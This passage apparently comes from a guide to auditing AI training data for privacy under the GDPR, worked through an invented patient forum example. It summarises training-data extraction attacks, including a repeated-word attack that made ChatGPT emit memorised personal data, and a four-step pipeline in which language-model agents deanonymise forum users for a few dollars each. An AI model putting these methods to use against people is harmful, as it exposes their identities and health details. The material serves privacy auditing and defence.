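In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues did this kind of audit on a much larger scale, using DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images scraped from the web for training AI models. They searched about 0.1% of it for personal information and checked possible matches by hand. They found credit cards, passports and birth certificates, as well as more than 800 job application documents, such as CVs, that they could connect to real people through web searches.

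CommonPool's creators had run software to detect and blur faces. The audit confirmed more than 800 faces that the software had missed, and estimated a total of about 102 million across the whole collection. Those faces would appear in at most 0.8% of the images. A filter can therefore miss faces in only a small percentage of images and still leave an enormous number of people exposed.

The dataset consists of images and captions, so its rates don't indicate how many names a forum archive contains. Auditors can still apply the method to other datasets, particularly the step of confirming that an apparent CV belongs to a real person. Pattern-matching software alone would also have counted templates and fictional characters.

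### Checking filters, duplicates, notices and opt-outs

After the filters have run, the auditor draws a fresh sample of 2,000 posts from the final training file. If the name filter works as measured, about eight will still contain a direct identifier. Finding fifty would suggest that the team is about to train on an earlier version of the file.

Forum software copies a post into every reply that quotes it, so forum data contains duplicates. The ferry worker's description of her blood disorder may appear in the file six times, which would make the model more likely to memorise it. The auditor counts exact copies and long shared passages before and after *deduplication*, the removal of repeated text.

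Quoting can also keep members' posts in the training data after they opt out. Suppose 1,200 members refuse to let the forum train on their 48,000 posts. Searching the training file by post number finds none of these posts, but searching by text finds 2,600 replies that quote them. The forum has to remove the quoted passages too.

To check the notices, the auditor compares the dates when a member wrote, when the forum told members about training, and when training began. Whether a notice arrives matters as much as what it says. If the forum emails all 50,000 members and 9,000 of the emails bounce, those 9,000 members have had no real chance to refuse. The cautious choice is to leave their posts out of the training data until they log in and see the notice.

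### The legitimate-interest test

Any processing of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1) of the GDPR. Companies that train models most often rely on *legitimate interest*, in Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this legal basis, adopted in final form on 10 November 2026, warn controllers not to choose it merely because it seems less demanding. They set three conditions, and the controller must meet and document all three before processing starts. An auditor can check the timing by comparing the date of the documented assessment with the training log.

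**The interest must be legitimate**, which means lawful, clearly articulated, and present rather than speculative. The EDPB's 2024 opinion gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as a possible example, and the forum's chatbot fits that description. "Improving our AI capabilities" would be too vague. The auditor asks for a written statement of the interest, evidence that the project exists (a budget or product plan is enough), and the notice in which the forum told members what the interest is. Flagging members for staff is a different interest with different effects, so it needs its own assessment.

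**Necessity.** The forum must show that it couldn't reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights. This condition is the easiest to test by experiment, and controllers who don't run one usually just assert that more data are better. The forum could fine-tune one model on all 2 million posts and another on 400,000 posts with names and personal stories removed, then have nurses rate both models' answers to 1,000 questions. If the nurses accept 81% of the first model's answers and 80% of the second's, chance could easily explain the difference, and the forum has little argument for using the other 1.6 million posts. The auditor should also ask whether the forum tried synthetic posts, which software writes to resemble real ones.

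**Balancing.** Even a necessary use is unlawful on this basis if people's interests, rights and freedoms override the controller's interest. The EDPB looks at the nature of the data, the context and likely consequences of the processing, and what people could reasonably expect. The auditor asks for old privacy notices, the forum's access settings, complaints, and a written account of how members could be harmed. On a patient forum, most of these factors weigh against the company. The posts are about illness, and members use nicknames because they don't want colleagues to recognise them. It is also a harm if members stop asking about embarrassing symptoms because a model might repeat them, even if it never does.

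A member who wrote "to help others" might reasonably expect other patients to read her advice, but she probably didn't expect a company to train a model on it. Telling her about the plan doesn't by itself create that expectation, although the EDPB lets controllers consider what they told her when they assess what she could reasonably expect.

Safeguards can change the outcome of the balancing test, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires. The forum can count an opt-out that works before training begins and doesn't require members to give a reason, or the removal of the most sensitive sections, but not ordinary security or answering access requests. The auditor should be able to see each safeguard operating, for example by registering a test member, opting out and checking the next training file.

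The test leaves a lot to judgement, so two careful auditors could disagree about the balance, but they should agree on whether the forum ran the necessity experiment. A missing experiment is a better reason to stop a project than general unease.

### Text scraped from elsewhere

The EDPB's scraping draft covers the 300,000 threads from the health board and calls for most of the work to be done before any copying. The company should define precise collection criteria, filter out categories of data it doesn't need, and consider synthetic data. For example, "threads since 2020 about side effects of these 30 medicines, without user profiles" is much closer to a precise criterion than "everything on the board".

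The company should also leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping. Many sites use a file called *robots.txt* to list the pages that automated visitors should avoid. These files change, so the auditor needs the copy from the day of the scrape to compare with the list of pages collected. The lack of such a file doesn't mean that the site has consented to scraping on its users' behalf, but the file does affect what users can expect. In the draft's examples, users of an open platform that tells them about possible scraping can reasonably expect it for AI training, while users of a platform that prohibits and blocks scraping cannot.

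The draft uses two example datasets to show when a developer must notify people individually. The first holds up to 20 years of posts from many websites, without direct identifiers. Contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, so the developer may instead publish a notice that names its sources as fully as it can. The second holds writing from the last two years by a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and the developer has to inform each of them. The health board's users would be closer to the people in the first dataset if they write under nicknames and the company has no addresses for them. The forum's own members have accounts and email addresses, so the forum could not argue that contacting them takes disproportionate effort, even apart from the stricter rule in Article 13.

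The draft leaves room for some scraping. It describes a text generator trained only on freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public themselves, with respect for copyright, safeguards against memorisation, and help for people who exercise their rights. In that case, the EDPB says, the balancing test "may generally be considered as met". It is hard to limit scraping to such material, because people also post a lot about each other on public web pages, and a scraper can't reliably tell this apart from what they post about themselves.

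### Sensitive data and *GC and Others*

Special-category data, such as health data, need an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis under Article 6. This is a problem for anyone who scrapes the web, because almost any large collection of web text contains some special-category data, even if nobody meant to collect it.

In its draft, the EDPB tries to solve this problem by drawing on *GC and Others* (2019), a Court of Justice ruling on search engines. The Court held that the prohibition on processing special categories of data applies to a search engine operator, but within the framework of its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator must act on requests to remove search results but need not check the whole web in advance.

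The EDPB thinks that this reasoning can sometimes apply to training on scraped text. The controller must show that its activity has relevant similarities with a search engine, that the sensitive data are incidental and residual, and that it could not reliably have identified and excluded them beforehand. It must then do what is within its power at every stage:

- filter before collection, and exclude websites where such data are part of the structure;
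- delete sensitive data as soon as anyone finds them, including after a plausible request from the person;
- test the model against extraction and filter its answers;
- monitor the answers in use, and fix the system when something sensitive gets through.

The comparison with search engines is a little strained. A search engine can drop one result and leave the rest of its index alone, but according to the draft itself, a developer can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. The draft also doesn't specify which similarities are enough. Developers of general models can fairly argue that nobody could lawfully train on web text without some such reading, but no court has to accept the analogy they rely on.

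In any case, the forum can't rely on the health data being incidental or hard to foresee, because anyone who copies a patient board knows that it is full of such data. The same is true of the forum's own archive, where 73% of the sampled posts contain health information.

The forum therefore needs an exception in Article 9(2). One covers data that a person has manifestly made public, but it's a poor fit for posts that only logged-in members can read, and it doesn't cover a member's description of a sister's miscarriage. Explicit consent is more promising. If 22,000 of the 50,000 members agree and they post at the average rate, the forum keeps about 880,000 posts, more than twice as many as the smaller model in the necessity experiment needed. The forum would still have to remove health details about relatives and other people who haven't agreed.

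### Starting from someone else's model

How the developer trained the downloaded model can also affect the forum's legal position. The EDPB's 2024 opinion considers models that were trained unlawfully, and distinguishes cases by who uses the model afterwards and whether it still contains personal data.

If a controller trains a model unlawfully and then uses it while it still contains personal data, authorities decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of the later use. Among other things, they consider whether training and use serve separate purposes. The forum would be in this position if it fine-tuned the model on the posts without a valid legal basis and then opened the chatbot to members.

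If a different controller uses a model that still contains personal data, authorities ask whether that controller made an appropriate assessment before using it. The forum takes this position towards the original developer. The check should cover where the personal data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement in the training. Its depth depends on the risks of the planned use, so a chatbot for patients justifies more than a quick review of the licence.

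If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before deployment, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation as long as that operation involves no personal data. If users then type personal data into the system, the controller needs a legal basis for processing those data, but the unlawful training doesn't make that processing unlawful. The developer remains liable for the training and has to prove that the model is anonymous, which is difficult for a language model.

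The forum could reasonably collect the developer's description of its training sources, its public privacy notice, any published decisions against it, and the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. The forum should write to the developer about any gaps and keep the replies. A developer who doesn't answer hasn't necessarily broken the law, but the forum will find it hard to justify choosing that developer's model if a comparable one is better documented.

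### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, including amendments to the rules on training data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the proposal would have changed the definition of personal data so that information that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily be personal. A new Article 88c would have confirmed legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* also describes a proposed exception for special-category data, Article 9(2)(k).

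The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed their position on the AI article. The slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* note that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for it in February 2026. By April the Council's draft explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October 2026, however, the member states' ambassadors agreed on a position that includes a version of it, now called Article 88bis.

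The agreed text, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in detail in *Daten-Omnibus*, keeps the current definition of personal data. A separate article provides that pseudonymised data are not personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind them, much as the Court held in *SRB*. Article 88bis allows controllers to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI, with safeguards and a right to object. The training data may include special-category data only incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

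*AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including the use of decades-old chats and of data about people who were never an AI company's customers. It adds that the safeguards in the text only repeat duties that companies already have.

Supporters see the change as a clarification. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest and would like the law to allow this explicitly. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* stresses that, under the Commission's version, developers would still have to assess necessity, minimise data and inform people. The Irish government, which chairs the Council's negotiations, expects the wider package to cut compliance costs. Business groups wanted the changes to go further. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*,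 from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, criticises an earlier retreat from the Commission's plans as a step in entirely the wrong direction.

The dispute is about whether Article 88bis decides the balancing test in advance. Cornelißen argues that it doesn't, because the article refers back to Article 6(1)(f), which includes the balancing test. That seems the better reading, and it would mean that the change mostly settles whether a legitimate interest exists, which is already the easiest condition to meet. noyb is right that the added safeguards contain little new. It is also plausible that companies would treat an article written specially for AI as a presumption in their favour, and that authorities would have to spend years arguing otherwise.

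noyb says that Germany supported the text. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it together with Austria and Estonia. The German objections he describes concern the lack of an impact assessment and the cookie rules, so the vote doesn't show that Germany opposed the AI article.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. That date may be optimistic, because Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, and Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament paused its work on the proposal because of a split within its largest political group, the EPP.

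The forum should therefore audit under the current GDPR. Waiting would probably not help it much. The Council's exception for sensitive data covers only data that ends up in a training set incidentally, and the forum would be training on health data on purpose.

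## Testing whether text has really been anonymised

Anonymous text falls outside the GDPR, so a forum that could anonymise its posts before training would avoid most of the difficulties with consent and health data. Anonymising the posts is still processing of personal data. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, it needs a legal basis and, for health data, an exception under Article 9. A controller can normally rely on the basis and exception that covered the earlier processing, if the anonymising belongs to the same activity and has the same purpose. The auditor then has to test whether the result is anonymous. The forum's figures are again invented.

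### Four ways to change a post

Suppose a forum member writes, "Anna here, 34, nurse in Harwick. My lupus flared up after two night shifts." The forum could change her post in four ways before releasing it or training a model on it.

| Method | What the post might become | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | "[NAME] here, [AGE], nurse in [PLACE]. My lupus flared up after two night shifts." | Her job, her illness, her phrasing, and any name the software missed |
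| Generalising | "Nurse in her thirties, from the north. My autoimmune disease flared up after two night shifts." | A broader description that her other posts can narrow again |
| Rewriting with a language model | "Working nights seems to have made my lupus worse." | Facts that the model took to be harmless, and possibly new errors |
| Replacing with synthetic posts | "I'm a baker, and my lupus gets worse when I start at 4 a.m." | Anything the generating model memorised from real posts |

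Masking is the cheapest method. The software usually combines a model that recognises names, places and dates with rules for things that follow a pattern, such as phone numbers. It does not mask "nurse" or "lupus" unless someone adds jobs and illnesses to its list, and masking the illnesses in a patient forum would leave text of little use.

Generalising a detail keeps the text true but makes it vaguer. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), a collection of court judgments for testing anonymisation software, gives the example of replacing "bronchitis" with "respiratory disease". Medical researchers can still use the vaguer term, whereas substituting a different disease would mislead them.

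Rewriting a post also changes its wording, which probably hides some of the writer's stylistic habits. Synthetic posts go furthest toward anonymity, because none of them has to correspond to a particular member. But the forum would typically generate them with a model fine-tuned on the real posts, so a phone number from a real post can still appear in a synthetic one.

### How many people fit one post

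Suppose the software removes only Anna's name. Harwick has 80,000 residents, 1% of whom are nurses. The nurses' ages are spread evenly over 45 years, and lupus affects 1 person in 2,000.

80,000 × 0.01 ÷ 45 ≈ 18 nurses aged 34

18 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.009 nurses aged 34 with lupus

Fewer than one in a hundred towns like Harwick would therefore contain such a person. Anna is one, but the chance that a second resident fits the description is still below 1%, so the post points to one person without naming anyone.

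The calculation treats the details as independent, but lupus mostly affects women and most nurses are women, so the true figure is perhaps twice as high. That makes no difference here, but an auditor should check for such links when the result is close to the limit.

The same arithmetic shows how much each change to the post achieves.

| What the post still reveals | Expected number of people who fit |
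|---|---|
| Nurse, 34, Harwick | 18 |
| Nurse, 34, Harwick, lupus | 0.009 |
| Nurse, 34, lupus, somewhere in a country of 10 million | 1.1 |
| Nurse in her thirties, a region of 1 million, an autoimmune disease (1 person in 20) | 111 |

Even with the town removed, about one person in the whole country would still fit. Generalising three details at once works much better, leaving 111 people who fit, but that figure holds only for a single post. If another of Anna's posts reveals something true of one person in ten, about 11 people remain, and a second such detail leaves about one.

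Only someone who knows these facts about Anna can use them. A colleague knows her job, age and town, and perhaps that she has lupus. The colleague would learn everything else Anna has written under the same nickname, including things she doesn't discuss at work.

### What recall measures and what it misses

Developers usually score anonymisation software by *recall*, the share of identifying words it removed, and *precision*, the share of removed words that needed removing. If Anna's posts contain 100 identifying words and the software misses only her phone number, recall is 99%, but anyone who reads the posts can still contact her.

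*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* deals with part of this problem. Twelve law students marked up 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to hide the identity of one named person in each. They labelled details that identify the person on their own, such as a full name or case number, as *direct identifiers*, and details that identify the person only in combination, such as a date or a job, as *quasi-identifiers*. Direct identifiers made up 4.4% of the marked passages and quasi-identifiers 63%, so an overall recall figure mostly reflects the quasi-identifiers.

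The benchmark therefore scores the two kinds separately, and by entity instead of by word:

Entity recall = entities with every mention masked ÷ entities that the annotators wanted masked

If a judgment mentions "Mr Doe" four times and the software masks only three of them, the software gets no credit for that entity. In the benchmark's short example, Microsoft's masking tool Presidio finds the name John Doe but misses the case number, so it scores 0.5 on direct identifiers.

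On the full test set, Presidio's ordinary recall was 0.707, but its entity recall on direct identifiers was only 0.460 because it missed every case number. Anyone can look up a case number and find the applicant. A general name-recognition model scored 0.940 on direct identifiers, partly because the case numbers happened to match its category for plain numbers, but more than half of the words it masked didn't need masking.

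Precision also has a weighted version, because masking an informative word loses more than masking a predictable one. Each masked word t is weighted by its information content, −log Pr(t), where Pr(t) is the probability a language model assigns to the word given the surrounding text. In base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of 50% has a weight of 1, and a word with a probability of 1% has a weight of about 6.6. Needlessly masking the second word is therefore penalised more than six times as heavily.

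The annotators often disagreed about quasi-identifiers, which is reasonable because hiding either a person's town or their job may be enough to prevent identification. The benchmark keeps each annotator's choices and averages over them. A forum that marks up its own test posts should do the same.

Even entity recall treats all quasi-identifiers alike, although a date of birth narrows down who someone could be far more than a gender does. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining re-identification risk directly in *RAT-Bench*. They drew profiles from US census data, invented matching names and contact details, and used a language model to write medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts about these people. They then ran 12 anonymisation tools on the texts and used another model, GPT-4.1, to infer the personal details from the output. A person counted as re-identified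 if the model recovered a direct identifier, or if the recovered details gave a more than 20% chance of correctly identifying them in the US population.

| Anonymisation | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual forms | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a masking prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
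| Average of the 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

The middle column is the most relevant to a forum, where people write phone numbers with words in them and give towns their local nicknames. Azure's good scores came partly from deleting a lot of harmless text. Language also matters. Presidio's re-identification rate for plainly stated details rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish on a smaller set of texts.

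These percentages don't apply directly to ordinary posts. Krčo and colleagues chose people whose details made them easy to identify, so the rates for average members would be lower. But GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a newer one may guess better if it doesn't refuse the task. The forum should run the same method on its own posts.

### Linking accounts to people

A description that fits only one person is harmless if nobody can find that person. The difficulty of finding them used to protect most people who wrote under nicknames, because an investigator needed hours for each account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of that protection is left.

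One study began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, nicknames and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A larger experiment matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts in four steps:

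1. A language model extracts facts that might identify the writer from each account's posts.
2. Software turns these summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries lie close together, and retrieves the 100 nearest accounts for each profile.
3. A model picks the likeliest of the 100, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The stronger model states its confidence, and the attacker keeps only matches above a threshold.

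With the threshold set so that 99% of matches were correct, the method identified 45.1% of the people. Steps 1 and 2 alone identified 4.4%, and an older statistical method, first used on Netflix film ratings, identified 0.1%.

People who write more are much easier to re-identify. In a test on Reddit's film forums, researchers split each user's posts into two sets and tried to match them using only the films mentioned. With 90% of matches correct, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An average forum member with 40 posts about one illness has probably left many such overlaps.

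Rates would probably be lower on a patient forum, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and they write a lot about their work. The researchers acknowledge this bias. They also report that Nyffenegger and colleagues found that even the best language models struggled to re-identify people in anonymised court decisions. But according to the same paper, Xin and colleagues showed that an attacker with some outside knowledge can infer sensitive facts from medical records and chatbot conversations even after commercial masking.

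Most of these tests also assume that the person is in the pool, which makes the attacker look more reliable than it is in practice. Lermen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for this. Let π be the share of members who have an outside profile to find. Among those members, let TPR be the share the attack matches correctly and FMR the share it matches to the wrong profile. Let FPIR be the share of members without a profile for whom the attack still names someone.

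Precision = π·TPR ÷ (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Suppose an attack on the forum has a TPR of 40%, an FMR of 2% and an FPIR of 1%. If every member has an outside profile, 95% of the attack's matches are correct. If only 5% of members have one, that figure falls to 66%. An attacker can raise it by accepting only the most confident matches. In the Reddit experiments, the researchers estimated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, an attacker who did this could find about 9% of those users with 90% precision.

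The low price also matters legally, because cost and time help determine which means of identification count, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce both. Attacking all 50,000 members at $1 to $4 each would cost $50,000 to $200,000, which might deter a data broker, but an employer curious about one member would pay $4 at most.

### Writing style

All of this relies mainly on what people say, but their writing style can also help identify them, and masking leaves it almost unchanged. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, compares features such as sentence structure and the frequency of small words ("of", "but", "just"). Researchers try to exclude the effect of topic, since different people can write about the same subject, such as lupus.

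The evidence on identifying writers by style alone comes from smaller groups. Lermen and colleagues note that PAN, the best-known series of shared tests, uses collections of around 100 authors. Picking one writer out of 50,000 is much harder. They suggest combining style with content, which seems the more realistic threat. A shortlist of 18 nurses is well within the range where style could identify the writer.

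To measure how often writing style alone can link a member's posts, the auditor can take members with long histories, blank out the medical and personal words in their posts, split each history in half, and check how often a style comparison matches the two halves. Repeating the test after a language model has rewritten the posts shows how much of the style the rewrite removed.

### Rewriting until a model can no longer guess

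The most promising defence uses the attacker's own tool, a language model that guesses the writer's personal traits from a text. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) have one model make these guesses. A model then rewrites the text to remove the clues behind them, and the cycle repeats. For Anna's post, the first round might produce the guess "nurse", based on her job title. If the rewrite says "after two nights on the ward", the next guess will probably be "works in a hospital", so the next rewrite has to remove the ward too.

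In tests with 13 models on real and synthetic online texts, the method beat commercial anonymisation software on both privacy and usefulness. Participants in a 50-person study clearly preferred texts anonymised by language models.

The method depends heavily on which traits the guessing model looks for. When Krčo and colleagues gave the model the exact list of details in their texts, only 2% of people remained re-identifiable from plainly stated details. The rate was 44% with a random five of the 15 items on that list, and 56% with Presidio's general list. The forum has no exact list, because nobody would think of adding "works at the ferry terminal" before reading the post that mentions it.

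Anonymising a patient forum's posts can also make them less useful. If a rewrite removes the night shifts from Anna's post because they hint at her job, the post loses its medical point. Krčo and colleagues measured usefulness by how many of the original words and phrases survive. That score would hardly change if a rewrite turned 5 mg into 50 mg, and readers may well prefer a fluent text to an accurate one. A better check is to have nurses compare 500 posts with their rewrites. If 60 rewrites have lost a detail on which the advice depends and four have changed a fact, the method makes about 12% of posts less useful and also creates a safety problem. Rewriting 2 million posts in several rounds also takes far more computing than masking them.

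### Auditing synthetic posts

Synthetic posts can reveal information about the posts a model was trained on, even though no member wrote them. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested this kind of leakage by planting artificial texts called canaries in collections of film reviews and news articles. They fine-tuned a model on each collection, had it write synthetic texts, and tried to tell from those texts alone which canaries had been in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news. When they had access to the model itself, their attack was almost perfect in most tests. A canary had to appear at least eight times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as it was through the model.

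The synthetic texts rarely repeated more than a few words of a canary in a row. The leaks showed up as slight changes in how often word pairs appeared, which an auditor who only searches for copied sentences would miss. Random strings of words work well as canaries for testing a model itself, but they seldom influence the synthetic text, because the model is unlikely to write anything like them. A canary that starts like an ordinary post and ends strangely works better for testing synthetic text.

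In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) planted 3,000 invented emails, ten times each, in the published emails of the energy company Enron. They fine-tuned a model on the result and had it write 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained a second model on the synthetic emails and checked whether it assigned higher probabilities to the planted emails than to 3,000 similar ones they had left out. This test revealed much more than counting word pairs did. The second model could sometimes even complete a planted email when given its beginning.

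The planted emails made up 6.4% of the training data, far more than any one member's share of a forum. The experiment also supports releasing synthetic text instead of a model, because an attacker with the fine-tuned model could identify the planted emails much more reliably than one with only the synthetic text.

A third method needs neither canaries nor access to a model. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) randomly divide the real data into a part that they use to generate synthetic text and a part that they hold back. They then search the synthetic text for rare details from both parts, such as one person's phone number. Details from the held-back part, which the researchers call *phantoms*, can't have come from the training data. They appear because a model that has learned the format of phone numbers, for example, will sometimes generate a real one by chance.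 In one financial dataset, 271 of 763 matches with personal details were phantoms.

Suppose the forum holds back a random half of its members and finds 400 rare details in its synthetic posts, each belonging to a different member. If the training had no influence, about 200 should belong to members in the training half. The count is suspicious at the 5% level if it reaches

c = p·M + √(½ · Σdᵢ² · ln(1/0.05))

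where p is the share of members in the training half (0.5), M is the number of matches (400), and dᵢ is the number of matches that belong to member i. Here c is about 224. If the forum finds 260 matches from the training half and 140 from the other, it has good evidence of leakage, and roughly 120 of the matches are probably due to the training.

The term with dᵢ matters because one member can supply many matches. If the same 400 matches came from only 20 members, with 20 matches each, the limit would rise to about 310, so 260 would fall below it and we could conclude nothing from that result.

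Amin and colleagues also derive a lower limit for ε, which measures how much one person's data can affect the output under differential privacy. With 400 separate members, the limit is about 0.36. If a supplier had promised the forum an ε of 0.1, this limit would be a reason to doubt the promise.

A result below the limit doesn't prove that the synthetic posts are safe, especially if the forum searched only for phone numbers and names. Phantoms also need attention before a release, because a synthetic post that attaches a real woman's phone number to an invented case of syphilis can hurt her even if it doesn't show that the training data leaked.

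### Applying the legal criteria to the forum

A member's record is their whole posting history, and few histories of 40 posts are alike. Suppose the auditor masks the archive, lists the towns, jobs, ages, illnesses and family details that remain, and finds that 48,700 of the 50,000 members have a unique combination. The data fail No Record Isolation, so the auditor has to check whether anyone could use a unique record to single out the member.

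Masked posts can usually still be traced to their authors, because the originals are still on the forum. Anyone who joins can search for "flared up after two night shifts" and find Anna's post, her nickname and the rest of her history. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* had the same problem with published judgments, and its annotators had to assume that the originals weren't online. A forum releasing its own posts can't assume this. Masking and light generalising therefore fail as long as the forum keeps running, however high their recall.

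Rewriting the posts prevents a direct search for them. The forum could also remove the nicknames and shuffle the posts, so that each post becomes a separate record. A post such as "Does this tablet contain lactose?" identifies nobody on its own. But this works only if an attacker can't work out which posts came from the same member. Lermen and colleagues tested something similar on Reddit. They split users' histories into two periods a year apart and tried to match them, which worked for about a third of users with 99% precision. The forum can run this test without learning anyone's name, and then run a harder version with single posts. If a model can regroup the posts of 600 out of 2,000 members, shuffling has failed for those members, and the auditor has to assess their histories as a whole.

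The last test is to try to name people from their posts. It should use volunteers, because sending members' posts to an outside AI service would itself disclose health data. Suppose 300 volunteers agree, including some with rare illnesses, and an agent with web search confidently and correctly names nine. The dataset fails, as it would if the agent had named only one. If the agent names nobody, up to about 1% of members, or 500 people, could still be identifiable, even if the volunteers are typical. They may not be, since people who worry most about being recognised are unlikely to volunteer.

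Synthetic posts have the best chance of passing, because they don't have to contain any member's record. The EDPB treats them much like AI models, so No Inference is the main test. Comparing members in the training data with members held back is a practical way to apply that test to the whole group, although it can miss one badly exposed member.

If the posts fail the test, the forum can still train on the masked or rewritten version, provided it treats that version as personal data. It has good reason to prefer that version to the originals. But the EDPB tells controllers not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable, so a notice promising members that the forum trains only on anonymised posts would be misleading.

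## Testing whether a model gives back personal data from its training text

A forum that can't anonymise its posts has to train its model on personal data, and the model may later reproduce some of it. To test for this, the auditor prompts the model and compares its output with the posts. The result depends on what counts as a match, how many times the auditor prompts the model, and whether a capable model could have guessed the text without training on it. The forum's figures in this section are also invented.

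### Four kinds of extraction

In a test of *verbatim extraction*, the tester gives the model the beginning of a training text, called the prefix, and checks whether the model continues with exactly the words that followed. Researchers commonly use a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. Those lengths suit books better than forum posts, where the damaging part may be only two words long.

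*Near-verbatim extraction* allows small differences from the training text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of a comma becoming a semicolon. How much difference to allow depends on the text. A post about its writer's illness still describes the illness if three words change, but a person's phone number with one wrong digit is no longer that person's number. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), a phone number counted as extracted only if every digit was right.

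*Probabilistic extraction* takes account of chance. A chatbot normally picks each token at random, favouring likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. The probability q of a particular continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a single attempt has a 0.1% chance (q) of producing a member's phone number. Then 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), most published evaluations nevertheless rely on a single query or on the model's most likely answer, which may not reflect real use.

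In *targeted extraction*, the tester gives the model a person's name, perhaps with some facts a colleague would know, and asks for a detail such as an email address or date of birth. Testers usually measure the share of people for whom the right answer is among the model's 5 or 50 most likely answers. The auditor should choose this cut-off separately for each kind of detail, because anyone can write to five email addresses, but a list of 50 possible home towns is much less useful.

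### The early attacks

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. They had the model write many texts, picked 1,800 that looked memorised, and asked GPT-2's developers to check them against the training data. The model had memorised 604 of them. Of these, 46 were texts other than news that named individuals, and 32 contained contact details.

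Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training text from ChatGPT, a commercial product. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, and after a few hundred repetitions it sometimes stopped and produced training text instead. For $200, they obtained more than 10,000 different passages. Of 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal data.

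These are old results on models that OpenAI has long since replaced, and the repeated-word attack didn't work on the other commercial models that Nasr and colleagues tried. But one of their comparisons still matters to auditors. They gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, and it completed only 3.5% of them correctly. A closely related model that OpenAI had not built for conversation completed 75%. A tester who had tested ChatGPT only this way would have concluded that it had memorised almost nothing.

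Newer models still memorise text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted a coding benchmark after finding that frontier models could reproduce the reference solutions word for word or nearly so. That finding concerns published code, so it is weak evidence of how often such models reveal private details.

### What makes a model memorise a text

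Repetition has the clearest effect in pre-training. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) searched the output of seven older open models for email addresses from the Enron emails in their training data. Across all tests, they recovered 0.2% of the addresses that occurred once and 26.9% of those that occurred at least 50 times. The rate stayed below 1% for addresses that occurred up to 13 times, then climbed steeply.

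Counting the copies of a text in the training file can understate the risk, because developers often run through fine-tuning data several times. The ferry worker's description of her blood disorder appears six times in the forum's file, so five passes would expose the model to it 30 times. Those exposures also come at the end of training, rather than before trillions of other tokens.

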